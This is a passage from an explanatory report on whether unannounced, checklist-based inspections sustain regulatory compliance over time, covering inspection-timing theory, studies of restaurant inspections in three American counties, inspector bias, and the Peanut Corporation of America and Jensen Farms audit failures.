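# Do unannounced, checklist-based audits sustain regulatory compliance over time?

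## What is being compared, and what lasting compliance means

Governments set rules for how restaurants store food, how factories dispose of waste and how hospitals care for patients, and they check compliance through visits called inspections or audits. Many regulators and private certifiers used to agree the date with the firm. Many have since switched to unannounced visits that score the firm against a detailed checklist and lead to a second visit or a penalty if the score is bad. They suspect that a firm that knows the date will tidy up for the visit and then relapse. It is hard to establish whether the newer visits work better, because auditors rarely see how a firm behaves on days when they aren't there. Auditors of frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, face the same difficulty.

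### Inspections and audits

The terms "inspection" and "audit" overlap. The US standards institute, NIST, uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition in its lexicon entry *inspection*, under which an inspector examines an item and decides whether it conforms to detailed requirements or, by professional judgement, to general ones. The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) stresses procedure in its glossary entry *Audit*, which defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. A food inspector who walks through a kitchen with a scoring sheet is doing both, and the authorities' choice of word makes little difference to what follows. The word can matter in law, however. Under the American rules for certifying food (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017), an audit by an accredited certifier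 does not count as an inspection under the food and drug statute, even though the auditor may look at the same production line.

Audits also differ in who conducts them. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) distinguish a firm's audits of itself (first party), audits by its customers or other interested parties (second party), and audits for certification or under a statute (third party). In a narrower and more common use, a third-party auditor is a private body, separate from both the firm and the regulator, that checks the firm and is often paid by it.

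### Three changes that usually arrive together

When a regulator reforms its inspections it tends to change three things at once, and each could affect compliance without the others.

One change is in how much notice the firm gets. A firm knows the date of an announced audit in advance but not the date of an unannounced one, though it may still be able to guess. If visits come about once a year, a firm that was inspected last month can relax until the next visit is nearly due. The inspection hazard describes this predictability. It is the chance that an inspection comes this week, given that none has come since the last one. With a fixed date, the hazard is zero until the week of the visit and then jumps to certainty. With roughly yearly visits, it stays near zero for months and then climbs. It is flat only if the regulator in effect draws lots every week.

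Flat hazards, where the chance of an inspection doesn't depend on the time since the last one, seem to be rare in practice. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, plot the hazard for nine American inspection regimes, including nursing homes, New York City restaurants, mines, public housing and drug manufacturers. In all nine, the time since the last visit is a good guide to whether the next is close, and nursing homes, at least, slacken when a visit is unlikely and recover as one becomes more likely. Some rules also give firms information about the timing. American food certifiers must audit "on an unannounced basis", according to the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of its regulations. But the firm first supplies a 30-day operating schedule, according to the text on FindLaw, so it has a fair idea of the month.

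A second change is to replace general judgement with a checklist. The ISO definition of inspection covers both. An experienced officer can judge whether a kitchen is hygienic overall, whereas in a checklist audit the auditor scores it item by item against a fixed written list of requirements, such as whether the refrigerator is below a stated temperature. A fixed list leaves less room for two auditors to disagree. The firm can also see from it what the authorities want and what nobody will check.

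The remaining change is follow-up enforcement, meaning the consequences a bad result triggers: a deadline for repairs, a re-inspection, a fine, a grade that customers can read, or closure. A regulator can attach these to an announced visit as easily as to an unannounced one.

Suppose an agency stops giving notice, issues a new checklist and doubles its fines in the same year, and violations fall over the next three. The fines alone may have caused the fall. A rise in recorded violations is just as hard to interpret. Auditors who arrive unannounced with a longer checklist will probably record more violations at first, even if firms behave as before, because they now see what earlier visits missed. Recorded violations can therefore rise whether compliance has worsened, stayed the same or even improved. To separate the effects of the three changes, a researcher needs a setting in which only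 one of them occurred, or in which firms were randomly assigned to different changes.

### Compliance on the day, between visits and over years

Audit-day compliance is how well a firm meets the rules while the auditor is present. Between-audit compliance is how well it meets them on days when no auditor is there, and lasting compliance is between-audit compliance that holds for months or years after a visit. The Italian accreditation body Accredia calls an inspection "a kind of photograph" of conformity at a given moment, so it shows audit-day compliance but may not reflect the other two. Under American food law, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the certifier must decide whether the firm complied at the time of the audit and whether it is likely to keep complying for as long as the certificate runs. The second decision is a forecast based on an audit that covers only a few days.

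Inspection scores alone cannot show how well establishments comply between inspections, which matters most for this question. Gandhi and colleagues note that researchers typically observe compliance only during inspections, and compliance on other days is probably different. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, argues that establishments that can see an inspector coming comply less on ordinary days than their scores suggest. A similar problem arises in large accounting firms, which inspect their own audit teams' work. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that teams put extra effort into the jobs that inspectors eventually selected, which raised their chance of a good rating. Inspectors' schedules can bias even honest scores, a problem that *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* examines in food-safety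 inspections.

Good scores over five years could therefore mean that an organization complied throughout, or only on the five days it was audited. Telling these apart requires a measure that does not depend on the auditor's presence, such as payroll records, pollution readings, injury claims or patient outcomes. Each has weaknesses, and most measure harm or effort rather than compliance itself, but all continue to accumulate after the auditor leaves.

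The distinction matters more for some rules than for others. Once a restaurant has paid for a second sink, it will meet that requirement at every later inspection without anyone making a new decision. Handwashing, however, has to be repeated every day, and staff can stop on the afternoon the inspector leaves. If a checklist includes both kinds of rule, its total score will show a lasting improvement even if staff go back to their old habits and only the equipment remains.

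Inspections can change behaviour in two ways. General deterrence is the fear of a possible visit, and it affects even firms that have never been inspected. Specific deterrence is the effect on a firm of having been caught, whether it paid a fine, repaired a fault or learned that the authorities are serious. After a yearly visit, specific deterrence encourages compliance, but general deterrence is weaker because the firm knows the next visit is a long way off. Measuring the two effects also requires different comparisons. A study that compares inspected firms with similar uninspected ones measures specific deterrence but tends to miss general deterrence, because both groups face the same threat of inspection.

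Researchers who use different scoring sheets often report their results in standard deviations, which measure how far firms' scores typically lie from the average. If clinics average 50 points out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, an effect of half a standard deviation is 5 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is enough to lift a clinic from the middle to about the 69th percentile. Standard deviations make results from different checklists comparable, but the size of an effect in this unit depends on how much the clinics' scores vary. The same 5-point gain, with the same benefit to patients, would count as a full standard deviation if the scores varied less and the standard deviation were 5.

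### When surprise pays

The basic theory assumes that each week a firm compares what it would save by ignoring a rule with the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance that an inspector comes and finds the lapse. The firm complies if the expected penalty is larger. Makofske states this logic and adds that much of the expected penalty disappears once a firm can tell when its chance of a visit is low.

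Suppose a firm saves $1,000 for each week it does not comply. An inspector visits once a year and always notices a lapse that week, but cannot tell whether the firm complied in earlier weeks. The firm can start and stop complying at will.

If the firm knows the audit date, it complies only in that week, or 1 week in 52. Any penalty above $1,000 is enough to make it comply that week, and raising the penalty, even to a million dollars, would not make it comply in any other week.

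If the visit instead always falls in the last 12 weeks of the year, with each week equally likely, the hazard is zero for the first 40 weeks and the firm ignores the rule. The hazard is 1 in 12 in the first week of the window, 1 in 11 in the second if no inspector has come, and so on until a visit is certain in the last week. If the penalty is above $12,000, compliance is worthwhile from the start of the window. The firm then complies until the inspector has visited, which takes 6.5 weeks on average, and stops complying afterward.

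Finally, the regulator could draw lots, making the chance of an audit 1 in 52 every week, whatever happened before. The firm would then make the same choice every week. At a penalty of $40,000, the expected cost of a lapse is about $769 a week, less than the $1,000 saved, so the firm never complies. At $60,000, the expected cost is about $1,154, so it always complies. The break-even penalty is $52,000.

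| Penalty | Known date | Some time in the last 12 weeks | Constant chance of 1 in 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,500 | 1 week | 0.8 weeks | 0 weeks |
| $40,000 | 1 week | 6.5 weeks | 0 weeks |
| $60,000 | 1 week | 6.5 weeks | 52 weeks |

*Average weeks of compliance per year in the worked example.*

Surprise improves compliance only when the penalty is large enough. Below the break-even penalty, complete unpredictability is the worst of the three arrangements, because the expected penalty in any one week is too small to make the firm comply. Even the 12-week window does worse than a fixed date if the penalty is small. At $4,500, the firm complies only in the last four weeks of the window, and two times in three the inspector has already come by then.

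The regulator can also lower the break-even penalty by visiting more often. A regulator that cannot raise the penalty above $40,000 could still obtain full compliance with random visits if it made a little over 1.3 a year. The break-even penalty rises when inspectors miss lapses, to $104,000 if they find only half of them.

The general result belongs to the economist Edward Lazear. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, showed that whether to announce what will be monitored depends on how costly monitoring is and how costly the desired behaviour is. The algebra is easiest to follow in the working paper behind the article, Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*. There are Z miles of road and G police officers, each of whom can watch one mile. Speeding is worth V per mile to a driver, and the fine is K. If the officers' positions are secret,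 the expected fine on any mile is KG/Z, and drivers speed everywhere when that is less than V. If the positions are public, drivers slow down on G miles and speed on the rest. Announcing is therefore better when

KG/Z < V < K

and secrecy is better when KG/Z exceeds V. Put weeks for miles, with Z = 52, G = 1 and V = $1,000, and the break-even of $52,000 drops out.

The all-or-nothing outcome comes from assuming that every driver and every mile is alike. When Lazear relaxes this assumption, the best choice depends on how compliance costs are distributed. In the firm's case, a $40,000 penalty with a constant chance of a visit would persuade every firm that saves less than $769 a week by not complying, but no others. Secrecy works well if most firms are in that group, but if most find compliance expensive, the regulator gets more compliance by concentrating on something it can enforce. It can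 also vary where and when it concentrates. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, found that police who want to minimise crime may do best with intermittent bursts of very heavy surveillance at random times.

Lazear was mainly interested in school examinations, but his argument about them also applies to checklists. If a teacher announces the questions, pupils learn only those answers, which is an improvement if they would otherwise have learned nothing and a loss if they would have studied the whole course. A published checklist similarly tells firms what inspectors will check. An unannounced audit based on one therefore keeps the date secret but not the content, though a regulator could in principle decide separately whether to disclose each. The case for an explicit list is strongest where firms find the rules hard to meet and penalties are modest.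 It is weakest where firms would otherwise have attended to all aspects of safety, because the list may narrow their attention to the listed items.

### When a known date does better

The worked example assumes that the inspector doesn't remember past inspections and that the regulator has no interest in learning more. Later theory drops both assumptions, and predictable inspections look better there than they do in the table.

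*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) considers a firm that cares about its reputation for quality and a regulator that may use inspections to keep the firm trying, to learn how it is doing, or both. If only effort matters, the cheapest policy is to inspect at random, with a constant chance of a visit. If information matters most, regular reviews on known dates are better, because the regulator learns little from a visit soon after the last one. When both matter, the best policy combines the two approaches. After an inspection, a firm gets a "holiday" from inspections for a fixed period. When it ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and puts the rest into a pool from which it draws at random.

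In this model, the firm keeps working through the holiday because quality persists. Neglect in March can still be visible in October. Without that persistence, the holiday would have the same effect as the yearly visit in the example above. Varas and colleagues suggest that random visits suit restaurant hygiene, since a restaurant could clean its kitchen just for a scheduled visit, and that scheduled checks suit aircraft maintenance, since the monitor badly needs to know about hazards and operators have their own reasons to avoid a crash. They assume that reputation disciplines firms and that fines are secondary, which fits a graded restaurant better than a factory with no public customers.

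In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) model neglect that leaves evidence, and an inspector who finds this evidence ends the relationship. In our example, suppose the inspector can read a full year's log and any lapse in it brings the penalty. A firm that knows the inspection date can no longer avoid the penalty by complying only that week. If it cheats at all, it may as well cheat all year and save $52,000, so it will comply throughout if the penalty is higher than that. A firm that faces a constant weekly chance of a visit can also expect to save $52,000 before it is caught, so the break-even penalty is the same and surprise adds no deterrence.

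In their model, the best inspection schedule depends on the kind of work. Random inspection is best where the task is mainly to prevent breakdowns, as with guarding a nuclear plant or managing a bank's risks. An operator who neglects such a job may well have an accident before a distant inspection date, so the prospect of punishment on that date does little to deter him, and he must face some chance of a visit soon. Where the task is mainly to achieve a breakthrough, as in a start-up, slacking delays success and prolongs the project. The slacker therefore expects to be around when the inspector comes, and a fixed date deters him at the lowest inspection cost. Most of what health and safety inspectors check is preventive work, but random inspection is not always best there. If evidence of neglect builds up slowly, a second visit soon after a clean one is largely wasted, and regular intervals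 are again best when the risk of breakdown is moderate.

Ball and Knoepfle also consider evidence of violations that fades once the firm starts complying again. If it fades fast, the firm can wait to comply until just before a known inspection date, so random visits become the better choice again. Surprise visits are therefore most useful where compliance is reversible and past conduct leaves no trace, as with hand washing, and least useful where past conduct shows in physical wear or in records the firm cannot falsify.

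A firm may also be willing to report its own lapses. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) model a regulator that wants the firm to comply and to report when it doesn't. In this model, the regulator secures the most compliance by inspecting at predictable intervals, and it suspends inspections while the firm reports that it is out of compliance.

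## Restaurant inspections in three American counties

Restaurant kitchens are a good place to study the effect of surprise, because much of the work that keeps food safe, such as washing hands and keeping cooked food hot, can lapse and resume without leaving a trace. Surprise should matter most for this kind of work. American counties also publish their inspection records, so a researcher can follow thousands of kitchens for years. The economist Makofske has done so in Los Angeles County, the Las Vegas area and Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix.

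### A routine visit

Inspectors visit every licensed food establishment in Las Vegas without notice at least once a year (Makofske 2020, *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*). Their form lists violations by severity. An imminent health hazard, such as a lack of drinkable water, closes the kitchen immediately. A critical violation, which bears directly on foodborne illness, adds 5 demerits, and a major violation adds 3. Breaches of good practice, the least serious category, have added none since 2013. The total determines a letter grade, which the restaurant must post where customers will see it as they come in. The fees in the table come from Makofske (2022), *Disclosure Policy Design and Regulatory Agent Behavior*.

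| Demerits | Result | Fee before February 2021 | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | A | None | Nothing until the next routine visit |
| 11–20 | B | $118 | Re-inspection within 15 business days |
| 21–40 | C | $477 | Re-inspection within 15 business days |
| Over 40 | Closure | $716 | Re-inspection and approval before reopening |

A restaurant that commits the same critical or major violation at two inspections in a row drops one letter grade. If it receives more than 10 demerits on re-inspection, it drops from a B to a C, or is closed if it already has a C.

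Los Angeles County works much the same way, but restaurants start with 100 points and lose some for each violation. Inspectors there come one to three times a year, depending on how risky the food is. Maricopa County requires two to four visits a year. Unusually, it lets the restaurant's person in charge decide before each inspection whether the county will publish a grade for it.

All three counties combine unannounced visits, a checklist and follow-up enforcement. Makofske's studies can isolate the effect of surprise because some kitchens were warned of inspections while the checklist and penalties stayed the same.

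### Kitchens that see the inspector coming

A casino, hotel or shopping mall may house several kitchens, and an inspector often checks more than one on the same trip. The first inspection is a surprise, but staff in the other kitchens have probably heard that the inspector is in the building by the time she reaches them. The order can change from trip to trip, so Makofske could compare the same kitchen's results with and without warning.

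The Los Angeles records gave dates but no times, so Makofske could not tell which kitchen in a building was inspected first. He instead compared days when the inspector visited only one kitchen in a building with days when she visited several, using 9,545 inspections of 1,913 establishments between October 2015 and March 2018. On the single-kitchen days, inspectors recorded 7.75% more violations and 16.3% more of the most serious kind. The true effect of surprise is probably larger, because the first kitchen in each group visit was also surprised, but he had to count it as forewarned. The absolute differences are modest: kitchens averaged 3.6 violations on group days, and inspectors found about 0.3 more per inspection on single-kitchen days. They found one more of the most serious violations in roughly every 36 inspections.

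The Las Vegas records include starting times, which allow a sharper comparison. Makofske examined 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants from January 2014 to March 2020. Restaurants that were not an inspector's first stop had 84 minutes' warning on average and received an average of 5.7 demerits. When inspectors visited the same restaurants first, they gave about 1.2 more demerits, an increase of 21%, and cited 31% more critical violations and 15% more major ones.

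A simple comparison of first stops with later stops gives a gap of 46% in demerits, more than twice the gap he found by comparing each restaurant with itself. Much of the larger gap arises because the restaurants that usually come first are dirtier in any case. Comparing a restaurant with itself removes this difference, along with any other that stays fixed over the years, such as the layout or the menu. The form and the fines are also the same on both occasions, so the remaining gap is mainly due to the warning.

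The gap might also arise because an inspector starts with the kitchen she suspects, or because she is tired by the time she reaches the last one. Makofske's results barely changed when he controlled for the restaurant's previous score, and they also held among inspectors who had not done the previous inspection. He tested for fatigue by dropping later stops that began more than an hour into the inspector's shift, and the gap stayed about the same.

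The best evidence for his interpretation is that staff mainly hid violations they could fix quickly. Surprised restaurants had 26% more violations that a manager can correct with a reminder, such as failing to wash hands. The difference was 18% when quick jobs, such as wiping down a surface, were also counted, and only 5% for faults that nobody can fix the same day, such as bad plumbing and pests. Inspector fatigue presumably wouldn't explain this pattern, because a tired inspector would miss broken plumbing as well as dirty hands.

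Given an hour and a half, staff could evidently correct the easily fixed violations for the length of a visit, which suggests that they knew the rules and could follow them. With weeks of notice, they could presumably also repair some of the faults that take longer to fix, so the Las Vegas figures may understate how much a fully announced audit conceals.

An unannounced inspection gives a fair picture of how a kitchen runs that day, but the day may not be typical, because the Las Vegas restaurants received about one inspection a year and could probably guess when the next was due. The comparison also cannot show whether unannounced inspections make kitchens cleaner over the year, because every restaurant in the sample received both kinds of visit and could not choose between them. Makofske argues that if every visit in Los Angeles were unannounced, kitchens that wanted to keep their scores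 would have to improve. That is plausible, but to test it he needed a place where the amount of warning changed for months at a time.

### Maricopa County's video inspections

On 20 May 2020, Maricopa County began to inspect some kitchens by video call, mainly those in or near hospitals, nursing homes and other places with people at high risk from COVID-19. Staff had to agree on a time for the call, so these audits were announced. Most other kitchens continued to receive unannounced visits. In *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, Makofske (2024) compared 619 kitchens that switched to video with 13,660 that did not, using inspections from 2018 to 2022.

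Staff know when a video inspection is coming, and the inspector sees less than on a visit. To isolate the effect of notice, Makofske began with five rules that inspectors checked by test in both formats. On video, staff had to hold a thermometer in the food or dip a test strip in the cleaning solution, so the inspector could miss little. Inspectors found 0.27 violations of these rules per visit before the switch to video, and 53% fewer on video. When unannounced visits resumed, violations returned to about their old level.

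About 94% of the improvement was already there at the first call, and none of it lasted into the later visits. This suggests that staff did not learn from taking the readings themselves, as county officials had hoped they would, because improvement from learning should have built up after the first call and lasted. Managers' decisions about grades support the same conclusion. Managers were 6.6% more likely to accept a published grade when the inspection was by video, and 27% more likely in kitchens that had sometimes accepted and sometimes declined before, apparently because they expected to do well.

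Makofske then looked at all violations to see whether kitchens had relaxed while they could count on a warning. Inspectors had found 0.66 violations per visit before the change. On video they found 39% fewer, partly because of the notice and partly because of the camera. The county did not announce that on-site visits were coming back, and at the first on-site visits, inspectors found 25% more violations than before the pandemic. They could see as much as they had in 2019, so the kitchens had probably become worse. In an April 2025 revision, Makofske puts the two figures at 41% and 28%.

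That first return visit is the closest any of the three studies comes to measuring compliance between audits, because it showed how kitchens behaved when they believed that nobody would come unannounced. Compliance was modestly worse, with about one extra violation in every six visits. When Makofske gave minor violations less weight, the increase in violations fell from 25% to 14.5%.

The rise in violations also did not last. In a June 2024 version of the paper, Makofske followed 430 kitchens that received two on-site visits in a row after the video period. Their severity-weighted violations were 19% above the pre-video level at the first visit and statistically indistinguishable from it at the second. One unannounced visit was apparently enough to restore the earlier level of compliance, but that compliance depended on the threat of another. At least two years of unannounced visits before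 the pandemic had not formed a habit strong enough to survive a period of scheduled video inspections.

A shortage of staff could also have lowered standards at hospitals and nursing homes, which had a harder pandemic than most restaurants. Makofske found no unusual change in 116 on-site visits to these kitchens in the first month of the pandemic, but conditions in 2021 may have been different. Violations of the five tested rules also returned only to their old level. But that comparison pools the first return visit with later ones, and if kitchens recovered quickly, the later visits would hide a temporary rise.

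The change also varied widely around the average. Among kitchens in the higher risk classes with the worst results in 2018, severity-weighted violations at the first return visit were between 31% and 46% above their earlier level, depending on the cutoff Makofske used. Lower-risk kitchens with no recorded violations in 2018 hardly changed. Some kitchens evidently keep clean for reasons unrelated to inspections, and he suggests that the county could move some of their visits to the kitchens that respond most to inspections.

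### How inspectors affect the score

All these results depend on what inspectors write down, and inspectors using the same checklist can record very different numbers of violations. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied 426,831 restaurant inspections in Florida, where the form had 55 items and inspectors recorded an average of 7.9 violations per inspection. After allowing for differences between restaurants, they estimated that the strictest inspector tended to record about 22 more violations than the most lenient, excluding a few outliers.

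The order of an inspector's visits also affects how many violations the inspector cites. Ibáñez and Toffel, in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, used inspections from Alaska and from counties in Illinois and New Jersey. They found that inspectors cite more violations after visiting a kitchen with poor compliance. Each extra violation at one stop raises the count at the next by 1.5%, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. Inspectors also tire, and citations fall by 3.2% with each further inspection in the day. At that rate, a restaurant that moves from first to fourth on the route will receive about 9% fewer citations for the same conditions.

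These errors should largely cancel out across a whole county, as long as inspectors keep similar schedules from year to year. A single restaurant's improvement from one visit to the next is less reliable, because it may only reflect a difference in the time of day.

Ibáñez and Toffel also estimated that better inspection schedules could spare Americans 19 million foodborne illnesses (*Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations*, Food Safety News, 2018). Federal health officials put the national total at 48 million cases a year. If the estimate is also annual, better schedules would prevent about two-fifths of all cases, which is hard to believe. Recording a violation does not by itself prevent an illness, and many people fall ill from food they cooked at home.

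Repeated visits by the same inspector are a more serious problem for measuring lasting compliance, because the results can look like steady improvement. In Florida, Jin and Lee found that inspectors who were new to a restaurant recorded 9.4 violations on average, 27% more than inspectors who had been there before. When the new inspector returned, she recorded far fewer violations, and her count changed little on later visits. The count rose again when another new inspector took over.

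Jin and Lee give two reasons why new inspectors find more violations. Restaurants learn what a particular inspector cares about and concentrate on that, and inspectors look less carefully once they know a place. After adjusting for differences in inspectors' standards, a new inspector still recorded 13–18% more violations than her predecessor had on a second visit. Jin and Lee attribute this mainly to the new inspector's closer attention. They doubt that restaurants were bribing inspectors, because only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine and a separate office set the amount.

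In Los Angeles, too, restaurants tend to get higher letter grades when the same inspector has visited many times, and their grades drop when a new inspector takes over. Customers also complain more about restaurants that have had the same inspector for a long time, which suggests that the higher grades do not reflect cleaner kitchens.

A study that compares an inspector's first visit with her second will therefore tend to find an improvement even if the kitchen is no cleaner. Comparing the first visits of successive new inspectors is fairer. When Jin and Lee did this, adjusting for the restaurant and for general trends, they found that critical violations fell slightly from one new inspector to the next, while other violations rose slightly. They suggest that restaurants permanently fix some critical faults once an inspector has cited them, which would be lasting compliance on a small scale.

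New equipment can make kitchens look worse. Florida gave its inspectors handheld devices that reminded them of possible violations. According to Makofske's summary of Jin and Lee's *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* (2014), recorded violations immediately rose by 11%, and later inspections suggested a modest improvement in restaurants' efforts. This is close to a test of the checklist on its own, since the devices changed what inspectors remembered to look for but not how much notice restaurants got.

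### Public grades and lenient inspectors

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade in the window. The economists Jin and Leslie found that scores rose substantially after the grade cards appeared and that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell. Writing in the magazine Choices, they called the improvement in hygiene dramatic. But an unusual number of restaurants scored just enough for an A, and inspectors said in interviews that restaurateurs put them under great pressure.

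Makofske (2020), in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption*, looked for signs that inspectors had been lenient. For some violations in Los Angeles, inspectors decide whether to deduct 2 points for a minor fault or 4 for a major one. Between 2014 and 2016, they chose the smaller deduction considerably more often when the choice could affect the restaurant's letter grade.

An inspector can also leave out a violation altogether, which is harder to detect because nobody else knows what she saw. A rule change in Las Vegas let Makofske estimate how often this happened. Until the end of 2012, each breach of good practice added 1 demerit. A restaurant that already had 10 demerits for more serious violations would keep its A if the inspector found nothing else, but one breach of good practice would lower its grade to a B, which brought a fee and a re-inspection. From January 2013,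 these breaches carried no demerits. Inspectors still had to record them but no longer had any reason to overlook them.

Restaurants with more serious violations normally have more minor ones too. In the records after 2013, this pattern holds up to the threshold for an A. Before 2013, it holds only up to 6 demerits, after which the number of minor violations drops. Makofske estimates that inspectors left out about a third of minor violations when a restaurant had 8 demerits for serious ones, about 45% when it had 9, and 90% when it had 10. Recorded minor violations also dropped near the threshold for a B, but not near 30 demerits, where the grade does not change. He also tested 40 inspectors individually and found significant under-reporting by 33.

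Makofske considers it unlikely that restaurants themselves aimed for exactly 10 demerits, because a kitchen would have to know in advance which serious violations the inspector would find and then avoid just enough minor ones. Some inspectors may have stopped looking for faults once a restaurant was close to a lower grade, rather than seeing faults and ignoring them.

This complicates the simple theory that a larger penalty always makes a firm more willing to comply. If inspectors think a penalty is too harsh for the fault, they may record fewer faults, and the expected penalty rises by less than the regulator intended. When the share of A grades rises after a county introduces public grades, some of the increase may therefore come from more lenient inspectors rather than cleaner kitchens. Hospital admissions do not depend on what inspectors record, so they provide better evidence than inspection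 scores do that the Los Angeles cards improved hygiene. Makofske suggests that counties publish the numerical score next to the letter, as Georgia does, so that less depends on a single demerit.

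## Food and medical-device factories: from announced to unannounced audits

Unlike a county inspector, who works for the public, the auditor who visits a factory often works for the factory. Supermarkets and cereal makers buy from far more plants than they can inspect, so many require a certificate instead. The factory chooses a certifier, pays its fee and agrees on a date for the audit. The auditor walks through the plant, reads its procedures and scores a long checklist. The factory can show the result to all its customers, and the next audit is usually about a year later.

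Under this arrangement, the firm knows when the auditor is coming, and the customer decides what happens after a bad score. The certifier also has a reason to score generously, because a client that fails can hire another certifier the next year. An experiment with pollution auditors in India, covered later, directly measures the effect of auditors' pay. In two well-documented failures in the food industry, the auditor gave a very high score shortly before people died.

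### Peanut Corporation of America

Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) made peanut butter, paste and chopped peanuts for other food companies at a plant in Blakely, Georgia. Kellogg, one of its customers, relied partly on audits by AIB International, a private auditor that PCA selected and paid. AIB's standard audit cost about $1,000, according to Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around*, and a much more thorough one cost $20,000 to $30,000.

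AIB gave the plant 910 points out of 1,000, a "superior" rating, in a report dated 27 March 2008. A second private auditor, NSF, gave it 91 out of 100 in April. PCA already had reason to know that something was wrong. *Inspectional Observations* (2009), the list of faults that US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigators gave the plant's manager, has 12 entries for products in which PCA's own tests had detected Salmonella. PCA had made seven of the 12 before the AIB audit. Each time, it retested the product, got a negative result and shipped it. Some of the first results may have been false alarms, but Salmonella can be spread unevenly through a batch, so a negative retest does not rule out contamination.

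Health officials linked PCA to an outbreak in January 2009, and FDA investigators inspected the plant between 9 and 27 January. They found Salmonella on the floor near finished products, mould on the walls and ceiling of a storage cooler, and cockroaches in a washroom. Staff washed their hands and rinsed mops in the same sink. After a positive test on one line, they had kept making peanut paste on it for more than three months without cleaning it. The plant relied on its roaster to kill bacteria, but nobody had established that the roaster's temperature and belt speed were sufficient. The outbreak made at least 714 people ill in 46 states, according to CDC's *2008-2009 Salmonella Outbreak Linked to Peanut Butter* (2009). Nine of them died and 166 went to hospital, as HealthDay's *Peanut Butter Products Linked to Salmonellosis Outbreak* reports.

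| Date | Who visited Blakely | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Nestlé's own auditors | No plan for hazards such as Salmonella; rodent droppings and live beetles |
| March 2008 | AIB, paid by PCA | 910 out of 1,000, "superior" |
| April 2008 | NSF | 91 out of 100, "excellent" |
| June 2008 | Georgia inspectors, under an FDA contract | Faults corrected during the visit |
| January 2009 | FDA investigators | Salmonella, mould, cockroaches, untested roaster |

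Advance notice probably explains part of the good scores. A former manager told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that staff thoroughly sanitised the plant only before the expected annual AIB inspections, and that "in a few weeks, things would go back to being a mess". But PCA called the 2008 audits "customary unannounced inspections" in a statement that QSR Magazine published. Both accounts could be true, since staff can prepare for a yearly visit without knowing the exact date.

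The best-known evidence that plants had advance notice of audits is an e-mail that Representative Bart Stupak read out at a congressional hearing in March 2009. In it, an AIB auditor told the plant manager at Peanut Corporation of America, "You lucky guy. I am your AIB auditor", and began to arrange a visit. Stupak said the audit led to a "superior" rating (SooToday's *Stupak statement on industry's role in protecting the nation's food supply*). AIB's president, James Munyon, replied that the e-mail concerned an audit planned for early 2009 that never took place (Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009)). The dates support Munyon, because the auditor wrote in December 2008, nine months after the "superior" report, and the company filed for bankruptcy in February 2009. The e-mail is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but it does show that the auditor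 and the plant were arranging the next visit together.

An unannounced audit might have caught the dirt, but an announced one could have found many of the other faults. Raw and roasted peanuts shared one open room, so bacteria from the raw nuts could reach the finished product, and staff could not have changed that layout just for the audit. The auditor could also have asked for proof that the roaster killed Salmonella.

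According to Munyon, both private auditors noted mould, poor maintenance, a risk of cross-contamination and the lack of a head of quality assurance. They still gave the plant 91%. In a total score, good marks for many minor items can offset a fault that could kill customers. The Las Vegas restaurant form partly avoids this, because an imminent health hazard closes the kitchen whatever its score on other items.

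The positive Salmonella tests were harder to find, because PCA did not volunteer them. In an e-mail that Stupak quoted, an official at a private auditing firm wrote that even the FDA had to "really pry into their documentation" to uncover them. An unannounced auditor who never sees the laboratory results would miss them too.

Stupak blamed the auditor's incentives, and the contrast with Nestlé supports him. Nestlé sent its own employees to Blakely in 2002 and to PCA's plant in Plainview, Texas, in 2006, found serious problems at both, and rejected PCA as a supplier. Each audit took a full day and cost about $1,800. AIB rated the Texas plant "superior" in 2008, and investigators found Salmonella there the next year, according to Medical Xpress (2009). But Nestlé's auditors visited years before AIB's and may have looked for different things. Georgia's inspectors, who did not work for PCA, also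 missed the contamination in June 2008. The previous inspection had noted no violations, according to FDA's *Establishment Inspection Report* (2008).

PCA's customers could also have read the reports more closely. Representative Henry Waxman said an earlier private audit had shown that the Georgia plant had no critical control points, which are steps, such as roasting, at which a plant destroys or keeps out a hazard (CIDRAP's *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009)). Kellogg's chief executive said the AIB reports he relied on had mentioned none of the hygiene problems that regulators later found, which is hard to reconcile with Munyon's account. Kellogg estimated that its recalls cost $65 million to $70 million. It then began to audit its suppliers of high-risk ingredients itself, and the retailer Costco stopped accepting AIB's audits, as Supermarket News reported.

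### Jensen Farms

Jensen Farms, a family business in Colorado, grew and packed cantaloupes. In July 2011 an auditor from Bio Food Safety, a subcontractor of the certifier Primus Labs, rated its packing facility "superior", with a score of 96 out of 100. The same firm had also rated the facility "superior" a year earlier, according to Meat+Poultry.

Within weeks, people who had eaten the melons began falling ill with listeriosis, a bacterial infection that is especially dangerous to old people and pregnant women. On 10 September, FDA inspectors took 39 samples in the packing facility, and 13 contained Listeria that matched three of the four outbreak strains (CIDRAP's *FDA links packing facility flaws to Listeria in cantaloupe*). FDA's outbreak page lists a final count of 146 people ill in 28 states, 30 deaths and one miscarriage.

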